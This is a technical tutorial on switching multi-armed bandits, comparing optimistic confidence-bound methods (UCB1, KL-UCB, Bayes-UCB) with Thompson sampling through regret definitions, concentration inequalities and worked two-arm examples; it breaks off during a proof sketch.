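# Thompson sampling and optimism in bandits whose rewards switch: which reward hypotheses each method explores

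## The switching bandit problem and how a method is scored

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among K options, called arms, and must learn their average rewards by trying them. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and receives a random reward, aiming to make the total as large as possible. In a switching bandit, the average rewards also jump from time to time without notice, so past rewards may no longer show which arm is best.

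Optimism and Thompson sampling are two well-known ways of choosing an arm. Optimistic methods such as UCB (upper confidence bound) pull the arm whose average reward could be highest, given the data so far. Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible guess about all the arms and pulls the arm that is best under that guess. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials and lists Microsoft, Google and Netflix among its later users.

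### The basic problem

In the simplest version of the bandit problem, each arm's mean reward never changes. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks one headline for each visitor and counts clicks. Each headline is an arm, and a click is a reward of 1. An arm whose reward is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise is called a Bernoulli arm, and its mean reward is that probability.

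The player sees only the reward of the pulled arm. The news site never learns whether the same visitor would have clicked a different headline, whereas an investor who buys one stock can still look up how the others did that day. The player must therefore use a round to learn about an arm, and the reward in that round may be low. This is the trade-off between exploration (pulling an arm to learn about it) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best now).

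A player who only exploits can get stuck on a bad arm. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimate, on three Bernoulli arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the worst arm pays on its first two pulls. The estimates for the other two arms stay at their starting value of 0.5. Further pulls bring the worst arm's estimate down towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the greedy rule keeps pulling it.

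### Switches

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied arms whose reward distributions stay constant for a period and then change abruptly at an unknown time. One of their examples is a radio user looking for an empty channel. If an arm changes while the learner is pulling other arms, the learner gets no evidence of the change until it pulls that arm again.

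Papers differ in what they call such a moment (switch, breakpoint, change point), but they mostly count in the same way. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) uses

$$\Upsilon_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\{\mu_{i,t}\neq\mu_{i,t+1}\text{ for some arm } i\},$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the mean reward of arm i in round t. A round in which ten arms change adds one to the count, and so does a round in which one arm changes. A switch in this sense need not alter which arm is best.

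Many theorems take the number of switches as given and allow them to fall at the worst possible times. A Bayesian method also needs a probability model of when switches happen. The usual choice is a constant switching rate h, the probability of a switch in any given round. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes how the run length, the number of rounds since the last switch, then changes: it drops to zero with probability h and otherwise grows by one. At h = 0.01, a stretch lasts 100 rounds on average, but one that has already lasted 500 rounds is no more likely to end in the next round than one that has just begun.

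Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, distinguish two versions of this model.

- **Global switching.** All arms change together, and each gets a new mean, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. There is one run length for the whole problem.
- **Per-arm switching.** Each arm changes on its own, independently of the rest, and has its own run length. With two arms that each switch at rate 0.01, at least one of them switches in about one round in 50.

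Under global switching, a sudden run of failures on one arm is evidence that the old data on every arm are out of date, whereas under per-arm switching it is evidence only about that arm. A market crash is closer to the global model, and an advertisement that people have grown tired of is closer to the per-arm one.

### Regret

The standard score is regret, the reward a player loses by comparison with someone who knows the means. When the means are fixed, let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean, $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ the gap of arm i, $I_t$ the arm pulled in round t, and $N_i(T)$ the number of times the player pulls arm i in T rounds. Stationary regret is

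$$R(T)=\mu^*T-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t}\right]=\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

The second form is often more useful because a bound on how often the player pulls each inferior arm is enough to bound regret.

Once the means can change there is no single $\mu^*$. Garivier and Moulines compare the player with someone who pulls the currently best arm in every round. This gives dynamic regret:

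$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_i\mu_{i,t}-\mu_{I_t,t}\right)\right].$$

A ten-round example shows how much the two can differ. Arm A has mean 0.6 throughout, while arm B has mean 0.3 for six rounds and 0.9 after that. The player tries B once early, returns to A, and notices B's improvement two rounds late. The last two columns add up the losses over the rounds in each row.

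| Rounds | Mean of A | Mean of B | Arm pulled | Loss against the current best arm | Loss against always pulling A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4–6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | A | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Up to round 6 the means are fixed and both measures give 0.3. After the switch the measures differ. A is the best single arm over all ten rounds (6.0 in total, against 5.4 for B), so the last column is the closest equivalent to stationary regret. It is negative because the player did better than always playing A, despite spending two rounds on the wrong arm after the switch. Dynamic regret counts the loss from those two rounds, which is why most work on switching bandits uses it.

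Dynamic regret also has a weakness, because its benchmark can be impossible to reach. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes one arm with mean 0.8 and a second whose mean is either 0 or 1. In the extreme case, a fair coin resets the second arm's mean in every round. Past rewards don't help predict the next toss, so the best possible play is to choose the first arm every time, for an expected total of 0.8T over T rounds. The benchmark uses the better arm in each round, for an expected total of 0.9T. The best possible play therefore has a dynamic regret of 0.1T, which looks like failure. This makes the size of a single regret figure harder to interpret, but two methods can still be compared on the same problem, because the benchmark cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other.

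Some experiments use a simpler score. Mellor and Shapiro mostly count the expected number of pulls of an arm that is not currently the best, which is 3 in the table. This count treats an arm that is worse by 0.01 the same as one that is worse by 0.5, so ranking methods by wrong pulls can give a different order from ranking them by reward lost.

### Fixed-gap and gap-free results

There are two kinds of regret theorem, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them. A fixed-gap result describes how regret grows with the horizon T when the gaps are held constant. A gap-free result bounds the worst-case regret over all gaps, including gaps that shrink as T grows.

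Slivkins proves both kinds of bound for a single method, which drops an arm once the data show it to be inferior. With fixed means, its regret is at most of order $\log T\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, where the sum runs over the inferior arms. It is also at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ whatever the gaps are. The second bound follows from the first. For any threshold ε, arms with a gap below ε together add at most εT to the regret, and the others add at most about $(K/\varepsilon)\log T$. Choosing ε to make these two amounts equal gives the second bound.

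With T = 10,000, one inferior arm and constants ignored, the fixed-gap bound is about 31 for a gap of 0.3 and about 9,200 for a gap of 0.001. The second bound is useless because 10,000 pulls of an arm that is worse by 0.001 lose only 10. The worst gap is near 0.03, where the bound and the loss from always pulling the inferior arm are both about 300. Because this worst gap shrinks as T grows, worst-case regret can grow like $\sqrt{T\log T}$ even though regret at every fixed gap grows only like $\log T$.

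*Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) explains why no single method can achieve logarithmic regret in each stretch between switches for every possible number of stretches. Detecting a change at an unknown time takes extra exploration, which forces regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Garivier and Moulines proved a lower bound of this order with the gaps held fixed. A fixed gap therefore helps much less when means switch than when they never change.

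The distinction still matters for particular methods. Sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ rounds of data, is the clearest case. For fixed gaps and a known number of switches, Garivier and Moulines bound its regret by order $\sqrt{\Upsilon_T\,T\log T}$ with a suitable window. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proved that its worst-case regret with at most one switch is at least

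$$\tfrac{1}{20}\min\{T,\ (K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\}$$

for every window from K to T rounds. At T = 1,000,000, $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so the difference is not a technicality. Yet the two results are compatible. In the stationary half of Mendelson and Tadmor's argument the gap stays constant during any one run, but they choose it to suit T, K and the window. The earlier bound on wrong pulls contains the factor $1/\Delta^2$, which grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

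Someone who can rule out small gaps in advance can use the fixed-gap figure. Otherwise, the gap-free figure is safer, though it may be pessimistic for the problem at hand.

### Prior, posterior and the Beta update

Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution over each arm's mean, and so do some optimistic methods. The distribution before any data is the prior, and the distribution after the data is the posterior. For a Bernoulli arm the convenient family is the Beta distribution, with density

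$$f(\theta;\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}\,\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1},\qquad 0<\theta<1,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only makes the total probability equal to one. The mean is α/(α+β), and the distribution narrows as α+β grows. Bayes' rule reduces to counting: a success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. Arms that the player did not pull keep their parameters. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every arm at Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution, under which all means between 0 and 1 are equally plausible.

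The running example from here on has two Bernoulli arms. Arm A has 60 successes in 100 pulls, and arm B has 6 successes in 20. From a uniform prior the posteriors are:

- **Arm A:** Beta(61, 41), with mean 0.598 and standard deviation 0.048.
- **Arm B:** Beta(7, 15), with mean 0.318 and standard deviation 0.097.

B looks much worse, but the uncertainty about it is twice as large.

Slivkins proves that when means are fixed, such posteriors depend only on the record of pulls and rewards, not on the method that produced it or the order of the rounds. Two methods with the same record can therefore share one posterior. Ignoring the order does no harm until the means can switch, when it becomes a serious defect. If arm A had returned a reward on its first 60 pulls and none on the next 40, its posterior would still be Beta(61, 41), although anyone looking at the sequence would suspect a switch.

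### What counts as a reward hypothesis

A reward hypothesis is a complete guess at the current state of the arms. With fixed rewards, it gives one mean reward for each arm, such as 0.58 for A and 0.41 for B. Every such hypothesis implies a best arm, which is A in this example.

In a switching model the guess also has to cover when each arm last changed. Under global switching that adds one run length, and under per-arm switching it adds one for each arm. The run length matters because it determines which data count. Given a run length of r, only rewards from the last r rounds bear on the current means, and everything older belongs to a state of affairs that has ended. Mellor and Shapiro write the posterior for the global case as a weighted sum over run lengths,

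$$P(\theta\mid D)=\sum_r P(\theta\mid D,r)\,P(r\mid D),$$

where θ stands for the current means of all arms and D for the record so far. Each term $P(\theta\mid D,r)$ is the ordinary Beta calculation, restricted to the last r rounds.

If the player has not pulled B in the last 20 rounds, none of B's 20 earlier rewards counts against the hypothesis "A is 0.6, B is 0.9, and B last changed 20 rounds ago", because they all came before the change. Given that change, B's mean is back at the uniform prior, where 0.9 is as plausible as 0.3. Under per-arm switching at rate 0.01, the probability that B switched at least once in those 20 rounds is about 18%, whatever rewards A gives. Under global switching, A's recent rewards can raise or lower that probability.

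In the running example, an optimistic method computes the highest mean for each arm that the data have not ruled out at a chosen error level, then picks the arm with the higher value. B's average is 0.30 lower than A's, but B has a fifth as many pulls, so a wider range of means is still possible. The method picks B only if this extra width makes up for the lower average. Thompson sampling draws one value from Beta(61, 41) for A and one from Beta(7, 15) for B, so its chance of picking B is the chance that B's draw is higher. If the mean rewards are fixed, both calculations need only the four counts. If the means can switch, both also depend on the order in which the 120 rewards arrived.

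## Building an optimistic bound from a concentration inequality

An optimistic method has to calculate the highest mean reward consistent with an arm's data. Most such methods start from a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of random rewards is far from the true mean.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

Take n rewards from one arm, each between 0 and 1 and each with mean μ, and let $\hat\mu_n$ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for any ε > 0,

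$$P(\hat\mu_n\le\mu-\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the same limit applies to an average that is too high by ε. If arm B's true mean were 0.6, the chance of an average of 0.3 or less would be at most 2.7% over 20 pulls and about 1.5 in 100 million over 100 pulls. The inequality uses only the range of the rewards, so it is often loose. For a Bernoulli arm with mean 0.6, the exact chance of six or fewer successes in 20 pulls is about 0.65%.

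To get an upper bound on the mean, choose an error probability and solve for ε. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, chose $t^{-4}$, where t is the number of rounds played so far. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}=t^{-4}$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. Their method, UCB1, pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index

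$$U_i(t)=\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled arm i and $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of those rewards.

The square root is the arm's exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the player pulls the arm. While the player pulls other arms, t keeps rising and the bonus grows, so UCB1 eventually returns to every arm. But the growth is very slow. If the player ignores an arm from round 120 to round 14,400, its bonus rises by only 41%.

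In the running example, arm A has 60 successes in 100 pulls, arm B has 6 in 20, and t = 120. The indices are

$$U_A=0.60+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 120}{100}}\approx0.91,\qquad U_B=0.30+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 120}{20}}\approx0.99.$$

UCB1 therefore pulls B, even though B's average is half of A's. If B's average stayed near 0.30, A would have the higher index again after about six more pulls of B.

### Why the number of pulls causes trouble

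Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of pulls fixed in advance, but in a bandit problem that number depends on the rewards. Suppose an arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a player pulls it once, then pulls it again only if the first pull paid. The average reward is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is 0.375, below the arm's true mean of 0.5, because the player stops collecting data after a low first reward and so doesn't correct the low average.

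The simplest remedy is a union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. The player can have pulled the arm at most $t$ times, so the chance that the bound fails for at least one possible count is at most $t\cdot t^{-4}=t^{-3}$. This is why UCB1 needs such a strict error level. Starting from $t^{-1}$ would only show that the chance of failure is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

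Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, used a martingale argument that wastes less. For one arm, let S(t) be the total reward so far, N(t) the number of pulls, and $\phi(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$, where X is a single reward. They followed the quantity

$$W_t=e^{\lambda S(t)-N(t)\phi(\lambda)}.$$

$W_t$ starts at 1. Pulling another arm leaves it unchanged, and pulling this arm doesn't raise its expected value. Its expectation therefore never exceeds 1, however the player decides when to pull, and the chance that it reaches $e^x$ is at most $e^{-x}$. With a negative λ, an unusually low average makes $W_t$ large, so low averages must be rare too.

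The best λ depends on the number of pulls, so Garivier and Cappé divided the possible counts into slices of geometrically increasing size and applied the argument once to each slice. With an error level of $e^{-\delta}$, accounting for the random count this way multiplies the bound on the failure probability by about $e\,\delta\ln t$, whereas the union bound multiplies it by t. For their choice of $\delta=\ln t+3\ln\ln t$, the two factors are almost equal at t = 120, but at t = 1,000,000 the factor from slicing is about 800 rather than a million. The smaller factor lets them use an error level much nearer to $1/t$ than to $t^{-4}$, which gives a smaller bonus.

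### How many times UCB1 pulls a bad arm

Suppose UCB1 pulls an inferior arm i. Its index must then be at least as high as the best arm's. Write $c_i$ and $c_*$ for the two bonuses, and $\hat\mu_*$ for the best arm's average. Auer and colleagues showed that at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best arm's average is too low by at least its bonus: $\hat\mu_*\le\mu^*-c_*$.
- Arm i's average is too high by at least its bonus: $\hat\mu_i\ge\mu_i+c_i$.
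- Arm i has had too few pulls, so that twice its bonus still exceeds the gap: $\Delta_i<2c_i$.

If all three were false, then

$$U_i=\hat\mu_i+c_i<\mu_i+2c_i\le\mu^*<\hat\mu_*+c_*=U_*,$$

and UCB1 would have pulled the best arm instead.

The rest of the proof counts how often each statement can hold. A shortage of pulls cures itself. Once the player has pulled arm i at least $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times, twice its bonus is no larger than the gap for the remainder of the T rounds. The two errors of estimation are rare. For any given pair of pull counts, each has probability at most $t^{-4}$, and there are at most $t^2$ pairs, so together they have probability at most $2t^{-2}$ in round t. Summed over all rounds, that comes to at most π²/3. The result is

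$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\le\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each such pull adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the arm contributes about $8\ln T/\Delta_i$ in total. This bound is for fixed gaps and holds at every $T$, whereas earlier results of this kind held only in the limit of large $T$.

The theorem's constant is loose. With true means of 0.6 and 0.3 and T = 10,000, the upper bound is about 823 pulls of the worse arm. If both averages equalled their true means, UCB1 would pull it only about 156 times. Most of the difference arises because the proof allows for the worse arm's average to be too high by its full bonus throughout.

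Runs also vary a good deal around the average number of pulls. Garivier and Cappé describe rare runs in which the best arm starts with poor rewards. The player then neglects it, has little chance to discover the mistake, and can lose an amount proportional to T. In a test with means of 0.9 and 0.8, Garivier and Cappé found that 1,000 simulations or fewer often made risky methods look better than they were, and they used 50,000.

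### The Lai and Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that some exploration is unavoidable. Their result covers methods whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of the given type. Without that condition, a player who always pulled A would be a counterexample, having no regret at all whenever A happened to be best. In the form given by Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, the bound for Bernoulli arms is

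$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]}{\ln T}\ge\frac{1}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)},\qquad d(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures the average evidence one pull gives against the hypothesis that the mean is q when the true mean is p.

Suppose again that the true means are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The player has to rule out the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A. Since d(0.3, 0.6) is 0.184, the data from n pulls of B are typically about $e^{-0.184n}$ times as likely under a mean of 0.6 as under the true mean of 0.3. To avoid B for most of T rounds, the player needs that ratio to be around 1/T, which takes about $\ln T/0.184$ pulls of B. This is about 50 pulls at T = 10,000, though the theorem describes only the limit of large T.

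UCB1 therefore has the right growth in T but too large a constant. Pinsker's inequality, $d(\mu_i,\mu^*)\ge2\Delta_i^2$, shows that the factor of 8 in its theorem is at least 16 times what the lower bound requires. Garivier and Cappé proved that UCB with the smaller bonus $\sqrt{(\ln t+3\ln\ln t)/(2n)}$ pulls an inferior arm about $\ln T/(2\Delta_i^2)$ times, which removes most of this excess. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that even a regret bound of this kind is only order-optimal for Bernoulli arms, because the gap in Pinsker's inequality leaves its constant larger than the lower bound's.

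How much that difference matters depends on where the means lie. The table compares the number of pulls per unit of ln T.

| Mean of the worse arm | Mean of the best arm | UCB with the smaller bonus, $1/(2\Delta^2)$ | Lai and Robbins, $1/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 50 | 22.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 200 | 60 |

Bernoulli rewards vary less when their mean is close to 0 or 1, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this fact. A bound that does would help an advertiser whose click rates are all below 10% much more than someone whose arms give a reward about half the time.

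### Tighter bounds

Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB builds the divergence into the index itself:

$$U_i(t)=\max\left\{q\in[0,1]:\ n_i\,d(\hat\mu_i,q)\le\ln t+c\ln\ln t\right\}.$$

The index is the highest mean that is still plausible given the arm's data. It can't exceed 1, whereas UCB1's index often does. The proof needs c = 3, but Garivier and Cappé recommend c = 0 in practice. For Bernoulli arms, the number of bad pulls matches the Lai and Robbins bound. Replacing d(p, q) with $2(p-q)^2$ gives an ordinary UCB index with the bonus $\sqrt{(\ln t+c\ln\ln t)/(2n)}$. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) likewise treats UCB as the version of KL-UCB for normal distributions. The two methods therefore differ only in how they measure the distance between an average and a possible mean.

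Bayes-UCB reaches a similar bound from the posterior. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, in *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms from a frequentist point*, defined the index as the quantile of order

$$1-\frac{1}{t(\ln T)^c}$$

of the arm's posterior. They proved that with a uniform prior and c of at least 5, it too matches the Lai and Robbins bound for Bernoulli arms. Kaufmann later extended the result, for a slightly modified index, to a wide class of priors and to other reward distributions such as Poisson. The error level is of order 1/t, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it, and setting c = 0 gives the quantile 1 − 1/t.

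Kaufmann and colleagues used an identity to study this quantile. When a and b are whole numbers, the chance that a Beta(a, b) variable is at least x equals the chance of at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 trials with success probability x. Arm B's posterior is Beta(7, 15), so its index at t = 120 is 0.569, the value of x for which the chance of six or fewer successes in 21 trials is 1/120. Arm A's posterior is Beta(61, 41), so the same calculation uses 60 or fewer successes in 101 trials. It gives a higher index, 0.710, so Bayes-UCB pulls A.

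UCB1 and Bayes-UCB thus give different results on the same data. The next table shows why. To isolate the effect of the error level, it includes the KL bound at UCB1's level and Hoeffding's bound at the level 1/t.

| Bound at t = 120 | Nominal error level | Index of A | Index of B | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 (Hoeffding) | $t^{-4}$ | 0.91 | 0.99 | B |
| KL bound at UCB1's level | $t^{-4}$ | 0.85 | 0.89 | B |
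| KL-UCB with c = 3 | $1/(t\ln^3 t)$ | 0.79 | 0.76 | A |
| Hoeffding at a looser level | $1/t$ | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| KL-UCB with c = 0 | $1/t$ | 0.74 | 0.64 | A |
| Bayes-UCB with c = 0 | $1/t$ | 0.71 | 0.57 | A |

The choice of arm here depends on the error level. Both inequalities give B the higher index at $t^{-4}$ and A the higher index at 1/t. At 1/t, switching from Hoeffding to the KL bound moves the indices by only about 0.01. The inequality matters more at $t^{-4}$, where B's index is close to 1. If B's mean were 0.99, six or fewer successes in 20 pulls would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, far below the level of 5 × 10⁻⁹ that UCB1 is meant to apply. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose to exclude that mean, but the KL bound excludes every mean above 0.89.

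All six rows use the same optimistic rule, so optimism alone doesn't determine which arm the player explores. The width of the bound matters as much, and it can considerably change when the player explores. UCB1 tries B at once, whereas with Hoeffding's bound at the level 1/t, the player would return to B only around round 410 if both averages stayed the same.

### Whether narrower bounds do better

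When means are fixed, experiments mostly favour the tighter bounds. Garivier and Cappé gave ordinary UCB the smaller bonus $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n)}$, so their comparison with KL-UCB mainly tests the choice of divergence. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, KL-UCB pulled the worse arm less often, but by less than the factor of two that the theory suggests. Its advantage was larger on ten arms, where the best mean was 0.1 and the others were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of 500 rounds each on two pairs of arms. UCB and KL-UCB performed about equally with means of 0.45 and 0.55, but KL-UCB was clearly better with means of 0.1 and 0.2. Bayes-UCB improved on KL-UCB in both cases.

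A bound can also be too narrow. Auer and colleagues tried UCB1-Tuned, which multiplies $\ln t/n$ inside the square root by an estimate of the arm's variance, capped at 1/4. In the running example the cap applies to both arms and the indices are 0.71 and 0.54, so B's index is even lower than under Bayes-UCB. UCB1-Tuned beat UCB1 in essentially all of their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. Garivier and Cappé later found that with means of 0.9 and 0.8, UCB1-Tuned performed only slightly worse than KL-UCB on average but had many more very bad runs. It did much better than standard KL-UCB on rewards that followed a truncated exponential distribution, where the variance was far below the worst case. A version of KL-UCB that used the divergence for exponential rewards matched it. When the form of the rewards is known, using the matching divergence is therefore a better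 first step than cutting the error level further.

### The assumption that a switch breaks

The proof for UCB1 needs less than one might expect. Auer and colleagues point out that rewards need not be independent across arms, or even independent over time on a single arm. It is enough that an arm's next reward has expected value $\mu_i$ whatever its earlier rewards were, with the same $\mu_i$ in every round. A switch breaks this condition, because the old and new rewards have different means. If an arm has $n_{\text{old}}$ rewards from before the switch and $n_{\text{new}}$ from after it, the average centres on

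$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}\,\mu_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}\,\mu_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}$$

rather than on the current mean.

Suppose B's mean jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 just after round 120, and the player pulls B in each of the next ten rounds. The expected nine successes would bring B's average to 15/30, or 0.5. Hoeffding's upper bound at the level 1/t would then be 0.78, which is below the true mean of 0.9 even though B's rewards have been typical. UCB1's larger bonus still keeps its index above 0.9, but only because B has few old rewards. With 1,000 old pulls averaging 0.3, ten new ones would raise the average to just 0.31, and UCB1's index at t = 2,000 would be about 0.43.

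Garivier and Moulines separate the error of such an average into random fluctuation and bias, the distance between the value it centres on and the current mean. The bonus allows only for the fluctuation. They proved a new inequality for averages that discount old rewards, but still had to treat the bias separately. The bias breaks the part of UCB1's proof that shows underestimates of the best arm are rare. Once B has become the best arm, its old rewards make underestimates normal, and the π²/3 limit on pulls caused by estimation errors no longer holds.

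## Choosing an arm by sampling from the posterior

Thompson sampling needs a posterior to draw from, but no upper bound.

### The procedure

For Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, the player keeps a count of successes $S_i$ and failures $F_i$ for each arm, all starting at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a value $\tilde\theta_i$ from Beta($S_i+1$, $F_i+1$) for every arm, independently.
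2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Add one to that arm's successes if the reward is 1, or to its failures if the reward is 0.

The draws together form one reward hypothesis. The player acts on it for a single round and then draws a new one.

For other rewards between 0 and 1, Agrawal and Goyal's *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* turns each reward into a success or a failure with a biased coin, so that a reward of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. An arm's chance of success then equals its mean reward, so results for Bernoulli arms still apply, though the coin flips add some noise.

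### Probability matching

Under this rule, the player pulls each arm with exactly the posterior probability that the arm is best. To see why, write $H_t$ for the record so far, $p(\theta\mid H_t)$ for the posterior density of the true means θ, and $a^*(\theta)$ for the best arm under θ. The draw $\tilde\theta$ has the same density, so the arm pulled, $A_t$, satisfies

$$P(A_t=i\mid H_t)=P(a^*(\tilde\theta)=i\mid H_t)=\int\mathbf 1\{a^*(\theta)=i\}\,p(\theta\mid H_t)\,d\theta=P(a^*(\theta)=i\mid H_t).$$

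Ties have probability zero when the posteriors are Beta distributions. The rest of the argument also holds for other posteriors and for dependent arms. The player can choose an arm with a single draw from the posterior, without computing the integral.

In the running example, arm A's posterior is Beta(61, 41) and arm B's is Beta(7, 15). Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, derives an exact formula for the chance that one Beta variable exceeds another when the parameters are whole numbers:

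$$P(\theta_B>\theta_A)=\sum_{i=0}^{\alpha_B-1}\frac{\mathcal B(\alpha_A+i,\ \beta_A+\beta_B)}{(\beta_B+i)\,\mathcal B(1+i,\beta_B)\,\mathcal B(\alpha_A,\beta_A)},\qquad \mathcal B(x,y)=\frac{\Gamma(x)\Gamma(y)}{\Gamma(x+y)}.$$

The seven terms add up to 0.0075, so the player pulls B with probability 0.75%, or about once in 134 rounds on the present data. A normal approximation gives 0.49%, which is too low because B's posterior has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. UCB1 pulls B immediately on the same data.

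About half of this probability comes from uncertainty about A. If the player knew that A's mean was exactly 0.598, the chance of pulling B would be about 0.37%. Further pulls of A therefore make pulling B less likely, as long as A's average stays the same.

Probability matching takes no direct account of how much a pull would teach the player. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, worked out what the rule optimises when there are two arms. Let x be the expected reward in the next round, which can lie anywhere between the two posterior means. Thompson sampling chooses the x that minimises

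$$\left(\mathbb E[\max(\theta_A,\theta_B)]-x\right)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A-\theta_B,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_A-\theta_B)\big).$$

The squared term alone would always favour the arm with the higher posterior mean. The other term penalises this greedy choice and vanishes once the player is certain which arm is better.

Qu and colleagues then compared the rule with the policy that minimises the total of these squared one-round regrets. They found that Thompson sampling can be too cautious. Suppose the player knows one arm's mean exactly, while the other arm has a slightly lower posterior mean but a wide posterior. The player learns nothing from pulling the known arm, so they should pull the uncertain one with certainty, but Thompson sampling pulls it only about half the time.

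### The revival of the method

Thompson's method remained obscure for most of the twentieth century. Interest returned after a few experimental studies around 2010, including Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They simulated 10 or 100 Bernoulli arms, where the best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others had means lower by 0.1 or 0.02. Thompson sampling had less regret than a UCB method with a tight bound, and its regret grew at close to the Lai and Robbins rate.

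They also tested Thompson sampling on display advertising, using real advertisements and page visits but simulated clicks. Its regret was 3.81%, modestly better than the 4.14% for the best version of UCB. Always showing the advertisement with the highest estimate had a regret of 5.00%.

Delayed feedback made a larger difference. In a simulated news site where new articles replaced old ones, regret over a million steps with immediate feedback was 24,145 for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 steps, regret was 226,220 for UCB and 59,256 for Thompson sampling. UCB keeps pulling the same arm until new data arrive, whereas Thompson sampling continues to vary its choices.

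Chapelle and Li also tried narrowing the posterior, for example by doubling both Beta parameters, which treats the data almost as if the player had seen each reward twice. Narrower posteriors often reduced average regret over realistic horizons, but some runs had very high regret. UCB1-Tuned had the same weakness, so the risk comes from exploring too little, whichever method the player uses.

### Guarantees for fixed means

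Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling. With two arms and a gap Δ, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\Delta^3}.$$

The proof for UCB1 does not apply to Thompson sampling. UCB1 gives a large bonus to an arm with few pulls, so a player who has pulled the worse arm often enough will rarely pull it again. Thompson sampling adds no such bonus, so the player can keep choosing the worse arm even after many pulls. If the player has never pulled the best arm, its sample is uniform between 0 and 1, and about 30% of the time it is lower than the sample from an arm of mean 0.3 that the player has pulled many times.

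Agrawal and Goyal therefore bounded the waiting time between pulls of the best arm. Once the player has pulled the worse arm about $24\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, that arm's posterior draws stay close to its true mean $\mu_2$. The player then pulls the best arm in each round with probability about $p=P(\tilde\theta_1>\mu_2)$, and the average wait for its next pull is $1/p-1$ rounds.

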